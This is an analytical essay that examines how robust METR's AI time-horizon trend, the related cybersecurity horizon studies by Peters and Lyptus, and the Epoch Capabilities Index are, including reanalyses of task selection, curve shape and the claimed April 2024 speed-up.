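Leaving out all of SWAA changed the horizons by less than 10%. That is reassuring for GPT-4 and its successors, but GPT-2's horizon can't be checked this way, because without SWAA there would be no data to estimate it from. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. GPT-4's horizon fell by about that much in January.

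### Does the fit look good only because of SWAA?

In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, the user shash42 questioned whether human time predicts AI success at all on longer tasks. The post is mostly about recent models. Only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range of the leading models' horizons that year. METR had published descriptions of HCAST's tasks, and many in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. A company that trained its models heavily on those subjects could raise their horizons. This would lift only the recent end of the trend line, because nobody can retrain GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

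Another of shash42's objections concerns the early models. Kwa and colleagues had plotted each task's average success rate across models against the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. To shash42, the straight line through the points seemed to fit well only among the SWAA tasks. Shash42 expected that without those tasks the line would be nearly vertical and fit very poorly.

A reader had Claude rerun the regression to check this. With SWAA, each doubling of task length lowers the average success rate by 7.2 percentage points, and the R² is 0.83. Without SWAA, the drop is 7.6 points per doubling and the R² is 0.51. With HCAST alone, the figures are 7.7 points and 0.48. The slopes are almost the same, so shash42 was wrong about the vertical line. Rank correlations, which measure whether longer tasks tend to be harder without assuming a straight line, showed a similar pattern,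 at −0.90 with SWAA and −0.71 without.

R² is still lower, but one of SWAA's makers replied in the comments that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R² by itself. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the differences in success, and R² would be zero no matter how good the method was. METR had built SWAA partly to widen the range.

This is correct, and it probably explains much of the drop. If tasks scattered around the line equally at all lengths, a fall from 0.83 to 0.51 would require the standard deviation of task lengths to shrink by a factor of about 2.3 when SWAA is removed. The full range shrinks only from about 17 doublings to 11, so some of the drop probably comes from greater scatter among the longer tasks. That would make sense, since most models pass nearly all of SWAA, which leaves little room for scatter there.

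The same reader also fitted S-shaped curves. When the curve's upper and lower limits weren't fixed, it levelled off at about 70% success on the shortest remaining tasks without SWAA, but reached about 100% with SWAA included. So among tasks longer than a minute, even the shortest aren't reliably easy, at least on average across these models. This is consistent with the jump in success rates that METR had noticed at one minute.

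shash42 made a further point that turns out to matter for all of METR's horizons. Using only each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, with β set to 0.7 for everyone, shash42 could recover the same exponential trend. It made no difference which tasks a model had passed.

The mathematics explains why. If β is fixed, the h that makes the results most probable is the one that satisfies

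Σ wᵢ sᵢ = Σ wᵢ σ(β(log h − log tᵢ))

where, for task i, sᵢ is the model's success rate, wᵢ is the task's weight and tᵢ is its human time. The left side is just the model's weighted total score. Two models with the same total on the same tasks get the same horizon, even if one passed the short tasks and the other the long ones. METR estimates β separately for each model, so in its own fit this holds only approximately.

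shash42 concluded that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the formula. That goes too far. As a METR employee replied, other curves produce the same trend, and it arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The steady rise is a fact about the models. If accuracy had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too. But the conversion from scores into minutes depends on the tasks METR happened to have at each length.

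### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined that conversion directly. The two statisticians took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and asked how difficulty for AI changes with human time. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Their first model drops this assumption:

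log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the AI model's ability. The slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty, are the same for every AI model, so results from all 26 models help determine f. Nguyen and Fithian let f be almost any smooth curve that never falls. If f is a straight line, the formula is the shared-slope version that METR had tried.

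Their second model gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f gives for its length, and allows tasks in the same family to be harder or easier together. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, the baseline fit would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all passes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than METR's method assumes, so the second model gives them less weight.

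In both models, f rises roughly in a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 20-minute task in METR's set is barely harder for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising an AI model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

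Horizons are very uncertain within a flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder. Suppose, for illustration, that going from 2 to 30 minutes, almost four doublings of human time, adds only as much difficulty as one doubling does elsewhere. An AI model whose ability rose by the equivalent of one ordinary doubling could then jump from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and an error of a quarter of a doubling in its estimated ability would change its horizon by a factor of about two.

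The estimates therefore change most for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. These models are of GPT-4's generation, the part of the series that also moved most in January. The two findings may be connected, because when METR fits a straight line to a relationship that has a flat stretch, the best line depends on how many tasks lie in and around that stretch, and adding 73 tasks changes that number.

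Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. They used four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks, and both models scored better than the straight line on all twelve combinations. Much of the gain came from the GPT-4-era AI models. For most individual AI models the uncertainty is too wide to show an improvement, so the evidence for one comes from all 26 taken together. METR had also tried flexible curves, which did not beat the shared slope, but it fitted a separate curve to each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why theirs did better.

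The cause of the flat stretch is less clear. One possible cause is how METR timed people, since much of the time that Kwa and colleagues recorded on short HCAST tasks was spent reading instructions and submitting answers. If two tasks differ in length mainly because one has longer instructions, they may be equally hard for an AI model. In that case, better timing could straighten the curve, but nobody has tested this.

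### Why the ability scores still reproduce METR's chart

The second model's horizons look quite different from METR's in the range of 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores, the α values, before converting them into minutes. Because the scores have no natural unit, they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The match was nearly exact, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer than the match with the second model's own horizons.

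The two calculations differ in how they convert α/β into a horizon. In METR's shared-slope version, α/β is the logarithm of the horizon in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian instead use the curve f to find the human time whose difficulty equals α/β, and the flat stretch affects the horizon at this step. It has little effect on ability, which depends on a model's results on every task, from seconds to many hours long, because it covers only some of those tasks. Over the whole range, a straight line is close enough to f to give almost the same abilities.

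shash42's observation about accuracy leads to the same place. With a shared slope, a model's ability is determined by its total score, whatever shape f has. Changing f changes how far apart two totals end up on the scale, but it can't reverse their order. Real data complicate this, because METR fits separate slopes and the second model weights attempts differently, but the main ingredient is the same in all of these methods.

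So METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length. The match would have failed if f had been further from a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think the ability scores could still be valuable, but that if f really bends, METR's figures for the affected models shouldn't be called time horizons. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fits don't use release dates.

### Which parts of the old series are stable

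All of these methods take METR's task lengths as given, so they don't account for errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this bias.

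The overall size of the rise is the most reliable part of the series. Scores rose by about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the largest change to any model in the January table was a fall of about 1.2 doublings, for the November GPT-4. The six-year rise remains large after a correction of that size, and the six-year doubling time stays near 200 days.

GPT-4's horizon in minutes is much less certain. The November version's horizon is 8.5 or 3.6 minutes, depending on the task set, and because of the flat stretch, even a good estimate of its ability doesn't give a reliable task length. A trend that starts in 2023 begins with these models. Its doubling time fell by a fifth when METR rebuilt its tests, which affects forecasts that use only the recent years.

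The scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have changed least in the series because nobody has run these models on the rebuilt tests. GPT-2 would probably fail almost all of the new HCAST tasks, so testing it on them would add little information. Testing GPT-3.5 would be more informative. Its horizon of 36 seconds is just below the length of the shortest HCAST tasks, so its results on a few new tasks of one or two minutes could change that estimate.

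## Old models on cybersecurity and mathematics tasks

Researchers outside METR have tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. They chose their own tasks but used METR's formula. METR later applied the formula to mathematics and several other fields, mostly using scores others had already published.

### Peters's cybersecurity tasks

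Sean Peters, a software engineer, paid for the first cybersecurity series himself. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) uses 552 tasks with estimated human completion times from half a second to 25 hours. The oldest model he tested was the largest version of GPT-2, which he had to run locally because no provider still offers it. He used davinci-002 as a stand-in for GPT-3, as METR did.

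Most of the tasks short enough for these models come from two sets. Peters wrote the first, CyBashBench, which has 200 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. In each task, the model writes a terminal command, completes one, or picks the right one from four options. He borrowed ideas from METR's SWAA and chose commands that security experts type so often they hardly need to think. The second set, NL2Bash, is an existing collection of plain-English descriptions with matching commands. Peters used 162 of these, which he estimated at 4 seconds to 4 minutes each.

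The longer tasks come from three collections of capture-the-flag contests, where competitors look for a piece of text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. The easiest take about 10 seconds, so they overlap in length with the short sets. Unlike METR's tasks, Peters's have no gap between 30 seconds and a minute.

His human completion times are much less reliable than METR's. He did some of the CyBashBench tasks by hand and estimated the times for the rest from those. For NL2Bash and two of the contest collections, he had Claude Opus 4 propose times, which he reviewed. Only the hardest collection, with 40 tasks, uses times from real competitors, measured as how long the first team took to solve each task.

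Peters found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, and that the best models of mid-2025 had reached 6 minutes. He gives no separate rate for recent years. His trend is based on seven models, with none between March 2022 and June 2024. He wanted to include GPT-4 but could no longer access it.

He shows GPT-2's horizon only on a chart, but the trend implies a rough value. He dates GPT-2 to November 2019, 67 months before his newest model. At one doubling every five months, that is about 13 doublings. Halving 6 minutes 13 times gives a few hundredths of a second, which is less time than anyone needs to read a question. Unless GPT-2 lies far above the fitted line, its horizon is extrapolated from the trend and is shorter than the shortest task in the test.

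Over 67 months, Peters's five-month doubling time produces about 14 times as much growth as METR's seven-month doubling time, although Peters writes that the two slopes almost match.

Some of his choices probably make the trend too steep. He gave GPT-2 and davinci-002 a score of zero on every contest task without running them. METR did this only for GPT-2, and only on tasks of a minute or more, whereas Peters's contest tasks start at 10 seconds. If GPT-3's horizon were 9 seconds, as METR estimated, the formula would give it nearly an even chance on a 10-second task, so assuming it fails lowers its estimated horizon. Contamination probably steepens the trend too. Peters thinks it nearly certain that many of his tasks were in models' training data, and later models had more opportunity to learn published solutions than GPT-2 did.

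The contest times have the opposite effect. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the first team to solve a task is faster than a typical expert. Peters agreed, and added that he had used these times as his main reference for the other contest tasks, which could explain much of the difference between his horizons and METR's. The short tasks don't depend on contest times, so a correction would raise the recent horizons and leave GPT-2's about the same. It's hard to say how large the correction should be. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) also calculates a horizon from contest times, and the result depends on what share of top teams counts as expert.

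### The Lyptus Research study

In November 2025, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) announced a larger study led by Jack Payne. The plan was to add two benchmarks based on real software flaws, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, to run each model several times, and to pay a security professional for time estimates.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study in 2026 that closely matches this plan. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study uses Peters's five benchmarks plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym. It looks like an updated version of Peters's study, so counting the two as separate confirmations of METR's trend would be a mistake.

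The oldest model in Lyptus's study is again GPT-2, followed by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the short tasks again come from CyBashBench and NL2Bash. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times, a clear improvement on Peters's estimates. The study has only 291 tasks, so Lyptus must have left out many of the original 552. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds.

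The table compares the three series that start with GPT-2. METR's figures are from Time Horizon 1.1, converted from days to months.

| Series | GPT-2 | Best model | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 2 seconds | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Peters, cybersecurity | a few hundredths of a second, from the trend | 6 minutes | about 5 months | none given |
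| Lyptus, cybersecurity | 30 seconds | 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months | 5.7 months |

Lyptus's estimate of GPT-2's horizon is several hundred times Peters's, though both studied the same field and used many of the same benchmarks. The gap is much smaller for newer models. Extrapolating back from Claude Opus 4.6 at Lyptus's recent rate gives a horizon of about 70 minutes for mid-2025, about 12 times Peters's figure. The true factor is probably smaller, because Claude Opus 4.6 lies above Lyptus's trend line. Because the estimates differ far more for old models than for recent ones, Lyptus's long-run doubling time is nearly ten months, compared with Peters's five.

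New human times could explain part of this. A horizon of 30 seconds is at the top of the range Peters gave for CyBashBench, so if GPT-2 passes about half of those tasks, the professionals probably estimated longer times for them than he did. The choice of which tasks to keep could also matter.

Lyptus's long-run doubling time depends heavily on GPT-2's horizon. Horizons grew from 30 seconds in February 2019 to 3.2 hours in February 2026, which is 8.6 doublings in 84 months, or one every 9.8 months. If GPT-2's horizon were 2 seconds, as on METR's tasks, the doubling time would be 6.7 months, and most of the apparent acceleration to 5.7 months would disappear.

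The recent end of the trend line also depends on how much computation the models are allowed. When Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it reached 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to benefit from the larger token budget, so the trend gets steeper, and the doubling time between these two models falls from 9.8 months to about 8.2.

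### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* instead used nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some basis for estimating human times. The tasks in these benchmarks were not written to suit GPT-2.

Public leaderboards often give only a model's overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and looked for the h that satisfies

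s = (1/N) × Σ [cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × σ(β(log h − log tᵢ))]

Here s is the model's overall score, N is the number of tasks, tᵢ is the human time for task i, and cᵢ is the chance of guessing it correctly. METR's main series does not correct for guessing. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and always differed from it by less than a factor of two. The errors grow when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length, so the shortcut is least reliable for very weak models.

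Two of the benchmarks test mathematics. MATH is a set of contest problems at five levels of difficulty. Kwa timed himself on 28 of them and solved 24. Mock AIME imitates an American school contest that allows three hours for 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. It then adjusted each time for a strong contestant's chance of answering correctly, which falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last.

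With that adjustment, a question that takes a person 24 minutes per attempt and is answered correctly one time in ten counts as four hours. If the last question is also the longest, the range from easiest to hardest grows from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 50, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. METR found a doubling time of about three months on Mock AIME. Without the adjustment, the same improvement in scores would give a doubling time more than twice as long.

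METR ran almost no models for this comparison, so each series can reach back only as far as the scores it borrowed.

| Series | Source of human times | Source of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | timed people, for most tasks | METR's own runs, from GPT-2 (2019) |
| MATH | Kwa's own attempts | public leaderboard, excluding models that used tools |
| Mock AIME | the exam's time limit | Epoch AI |
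| GPQA Diamond, science questions | estimates by two experts per question | Epoch AI |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | Kwa's practice times on similar problems | leaderboard, from Claude 3 Haiku (2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | annotators' guesses | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld and WebArena, using a computer or browser | recorded demonstrations | leaderboards |
| Tesla's self-driving software | driving time, worked out from distance | reports from drivers and tracking apps |

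Scores from older models would often add nothing, because METR calculates each doubling time over the period in which the trend rises from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the benchmark's task lengths and excludes models below that range. GPT-2 would be far below it on Mock AIME, where even the easiest question takes people about 5 minutes. To get a longer trend, METR suggests timing people on MNIST and ImageNet, two classic tests of image recognition.

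The comparison tests the recent rate of progress but gives almost no evidence about the pace between GPT-2 and GPT-4. On mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR concluded that its recent software trend was probably not an outlier, which seems fair for tasks that involve reasoning and have clear answers.

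The same limit applies to two other cybersecurity series. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that the UK AI Security Institute began in November 2023. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It depends less on METR's method because it doesn't convert scores into human time, but its trend starts in early 2025.

### How independent the repeats are

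In the cybersecurity studies, Peters and Lyptus used different long tasks than METR did and took human times from other sources. Peters also ran his contest tasks in Inspect before METR had switched to it. Horizons still rose enormously after 2019, so a peculiarity of HCAST, METR's baseliners or METR's old software can't explain the rise.

Other errors could affect all three series in the same way. If davinci-002 is more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020, METR's and Peters's series both start too high in that year, and Lyptus's does too if it used the same substitute. Peters also modelled part of CyBashBench on SWAA, and both METR and Peters knew roughly what GPT-2 could do when they wrote their tasks. Both projects switch from single answers to work with tools as the tasks get longer. If that switch makes old models look too strong or too weak compared with new ones, any study that repeats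 the design will have the same error.

All these series, including METR's comparison across domains, also use the same formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Agreement between them is therefore not evidence for that assumption. METR's comparison also leaves out benchmarks where longer tasks are barely harder for models, such as questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and still 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. (METR used the length of the video here, which may be a poor guide to how long a person needs.) The remaining series therefore cover only fields where the method works.

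Whether doubling times agree can also depend on which periods are compared. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 nearly matches the 172 days that Kwa and colleagues found for software models from 2023 to 2025. But METR's newer estimate for the period since 2024 is about half of Lyptus's figure.

The disagreement about GPT-2 may be the most useful result. Lyptus's figure is 15 times METR's, more than the factor of ten that Kwa had thought unlikely, while Peters's trend implies a value lower than METR's by an even larger factor. The large rise since 2019 is still well supported, but the long-run doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from five to ten months, depending on the tasks.

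NL2Bash could narrow this down. Other people wrote its tasks for a different purpose, and Peters estimates they take people from 4 seconds to 4 minutes, which covers the gap between SWAA and HCAST. If someone properly timed people on these tasks and reported the old models' results on them alone, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 would have horizons that don't depend on short tasks written for the trend line.

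## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the models it leaves out

METR, Peters and Lyptus all had to find or write easy tasks for GPT-2. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not need such tasks, because it can use results from tests run on old models when they were new. Its published trend still begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, although the mathematics would allow an earlier start. The missing years matter for Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up by about 90% from April 2024.

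### Capability, difficulty and slope

Besides the capability C of each model and the difficulty D of each benchmark, Ho and colleagues estimate a slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula and α, like METR's β, sets how steep the curve is. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine learning test, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. They are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but models also reach its floor or ceiling sooner.

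The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Overall scores are much easier to find than results for each question, so the method can draw on many more tests. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts all of them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on large values. The known scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

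The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The index stretches and shifts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150:

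index = 130 + 20 × (C − C(Sonnet)) / (C(GPT-5) − C(Sonnet))

One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 index points. Epoch AI says that only differences between models' index values are meaningful.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026. The formula for the score is the same, but the new fit gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The two anchor models have no uncertainty, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them. The analyses discussed below predate this change.

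The method assumes that one number can describe a model. Its predictions had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but some were clearly wrong. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild, uses four dimensions instead of one. Using a single number is a bigger assumption over a long period, because developers tested old models mostly on short questions about language and facts, while many of the newest benchmarks involve long coding or computer tasks.

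### A chain of three models

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have slopes of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Model C scores 50% on the hard test. Turning the formula around converts a score s into a distance:

C − D = ln(s / (1 − s))

The log-odds of B's score on the easy test are ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, so B is 2 units above A. On the hard test, B's log-odds are about −2, so the hard test is 2 units above B. Model C is level with the hard test, so it is 4 units above A, though A and C share no test.

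If B had scored 95% on the easy test, the distance between A and B would be ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9, and C would be about 4.9 units above A. Raising one of B's scores by seven percentage points would therefore add almost a whole unit to the distance between A and C. On the paper's scale, that is nearly two years of progress at the average pace since 2023. In the middle of the range, a seven-point rise, from 50% to 57%, adds less than 0.3 units.

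Scores near the ceiling often contain small errors. If 3% of the easy test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score 97%. B's 95% is then 97.9% of the maximum, and the distance from A to C grows to about 5.9. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a correction of this kind for tests with a known error rate, but nobody knows the rate for every test. Contamination has a similar effect. If some of the easy test's answers were in B's training data, B's score goes up and A looks weaker by comparison.

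*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, roughly estimates this loss of precision for the top tier of FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics tests. A score of 50% would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, and a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The post warns readers not to rely on the exact curves, which come from a very simplified model.

A real fit has many chains, so one bad link may not distort it much. Least squares also limits the error, because near the ceiling a large change in capability barely changes the predicted score, so the fit depends mostly on other results, if there are any. To connect old models with new ones, some models must score well below the ceiling on an easy test and clearly above the floor on a harder one.

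### Old scores can change later

The same chain shows how a new benchmark can change the relative score of a model that never took it. Suppose B and C both take a third test, and their results put them 3 units apart instead of 2. The fit then puts the gap between 2 and 3 units, so C ends up between 4 and 5 units above A, even though A has no new result.

The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, can add to the effect. They are 0.84 units apart in the paper. If a new benchmark pushed GPT-5 another 0.1 units ahead, they would still be 20 points apart on the index, so all other distances would shrink by about a tenth. GPT-4, some 4 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would rise by less than half a point, while a weak model at 90 would rise to about 94.

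Two of Epoch AI's tables show old scores moving in this way. The first accompanies *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025. The second is in *ECI frontier trend* and dates from September 2026. Every model that appears in both tables and scored below 100 in the first went up, by between 2.6 and 11 points. Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 91.4 to 96.0 and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B from 51.7 to 62.9, but GPT-4 rose only from 125.8 to 126.2. New benchmarks, new scores for these models and a different selection of models could all have contributed, and the tables don't separate their effects.

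Epoch AI tells users that a model's score may shift slightly even when there is no new data for that model. GPT-4's score did shift only slightly, but the change for the weakest model here is equivalent to about nine months of progress at the recent pace. If the series is extended back to weaker models, the oldest scores will probably shift the most.

### Why the index starts in 2023

When the index came out, a LessWrong reader assumed that Epoch had left out models from before 2023 because they couldn't be tested on later benchmarks. Epoch replied in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that there was no technical problem. It had left them out because its data on them was sparse, and the noisy estimates could mislead people. The reader also suggested adding older, saturated benchmarks, but Epoch already used several, including GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande.

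The exclusion still applied in September 2026, when Epoch AI gave the same reason for it and hoped to increase coverage. By then the index had 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Only 13 of the benchmarks were older tests of language, knowledge, common sense and school-level problems, on which a model from 2019 or 2020 might score above chance. Epoch takes the scores on all 13 from developers' reports. For newer models, it guards against selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but those checks do little for old models, whose scores come mainly from what their developers chose to publish.

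The reply on LessWrong was right about the formula, but the Bayesian version also has a rule that could exclude very weak models even with complete data. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after rescaling multiple-choice results so that guessing counts as zero. WinoGrande has two options per question, so a raw score of 60% becomes 20% and counts towards the four, while 54% becomes 8% and doesn't. GPT-2 could be run on all 13 old tests and still not qualify if it scored close to chance on most of them.

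The paper's data go back to 2019, but Ho and colleagues left the early scores out of their main analysis because there are only about 100 of them, from a handful of models. With those scores included, progress averages 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55. It still accelerates in 2024, to about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

"GPT-3" in this longer series is text-davinci-001, a version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. It scores 1.01, compared with 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5 in the same fit. The score therefore rose more from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues point out that this is contrary to many people's impression, though they consider the early estimates especially unreliable.

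Whether the pace also rose after GPT-4 depends on the date given to the GPT-3 score. If the score is dated to GPT-3's release in May 2020, the pace nearly doubled, from about 0.22 units a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 0.41 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If it is dated to January 2022, Epoch's date for OpenAI's instruction-trained GPT-3, the earlier pace was 0.54 units a year, so the pace fell.

The same score offers a rough check on METR's early horizons that doesn't use METR's short tasks. Ho and colleagues compared their capabilities with METR's horizons and found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits fairly well, with an R² of 0.85:

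horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A capability of 1.01 gives a time horizon of about 26 seconds. METR's figures were 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, so a version in between should be close to that. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the line comes from newer models and an error of 0.2 in capability would change the estimate by a factor of two.

### Did progress speed up in April 2024?

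To look for a change in pace, Epoch AI added models from as early as December 2021 and accepted as few as three scores for models released before 2023. It found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it left those years out to avoid a gap. From the 149 models that remained, it kept the 17 that set a new high score when they came out.

Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year until that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch rounds up to a 90% acceleration.

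Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break, AIC by odds of 13.5 to 1 and BIC by 5.7 to 1. But there are only 17 data points, and the usual small-sample correction to AIC lowers its odds to about 4 to 1.

Epoch also resampled its data 2,000 times. The two-line version scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. A similar exercise gave 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so this analysis doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

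Only six of the 17 points come before the break:

| Model | Released | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89 to 116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94 to 127 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
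| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |

Epoch excludes four of these models from its published index because their scores are too uncertain. Gopher's interval spans 27 points, more than the 22.5-point rise from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch's description, its resampling redraws the models but doesn't vary their scores within these intervals, so the range of 1.3 to 3.1 is probably too narrow.

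The early rise is also very uneven. Almost two thirds of it falls in the 14 weeks between Gopher and GPT-3.5. From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, the score rose by only about 4 points a year, and from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus by less than 1 point a year. The later pace of 15.5 points a year is therefore nearly four times the earlier one if the series starts with GPT-3.5, and almost 20 times if it starts with GPT-4. These are rates between two models, and a new fit would also move the breakpoint. The factor of 20 is misleading because GPT-4 was far ahead of anything before it, and starting a series with an exceptional model makes the following year look slow.

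Epoch says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. It is believable that there would still be a speed-up, since leaving out the oldest models only makes it look bigger. The 90% figure is less certain, because it depends on Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing being about as weak as the index estimates.

Ho and colleagues had found a similar break, also in April 2024, with progress rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of their chosen threshold of 2. Their method also gave false positives 38% of the time on average in simulated data with no acceleration, so they recommend it only for flagging changes to investigate further. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are only 0.07 units apart in their table, so the slope of 0.35 must come largely from other models, probably weaker ones released shortly before GPT-4, such as LLaMA.

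### Reasoning models and a second test

Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the end of the 90% range for the date of the break. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because Epoch's two lines have to meet, so the fit can't include a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought one, the closest fit would bend upwards too early.

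Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump and compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and a WeirdML score. It tested each curve on results that came after the data used to fit it, and judged it mainly by its errors over the next six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent model releases weren't mistaken for faster progress.

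Progress sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics score. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch doesn't claim a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

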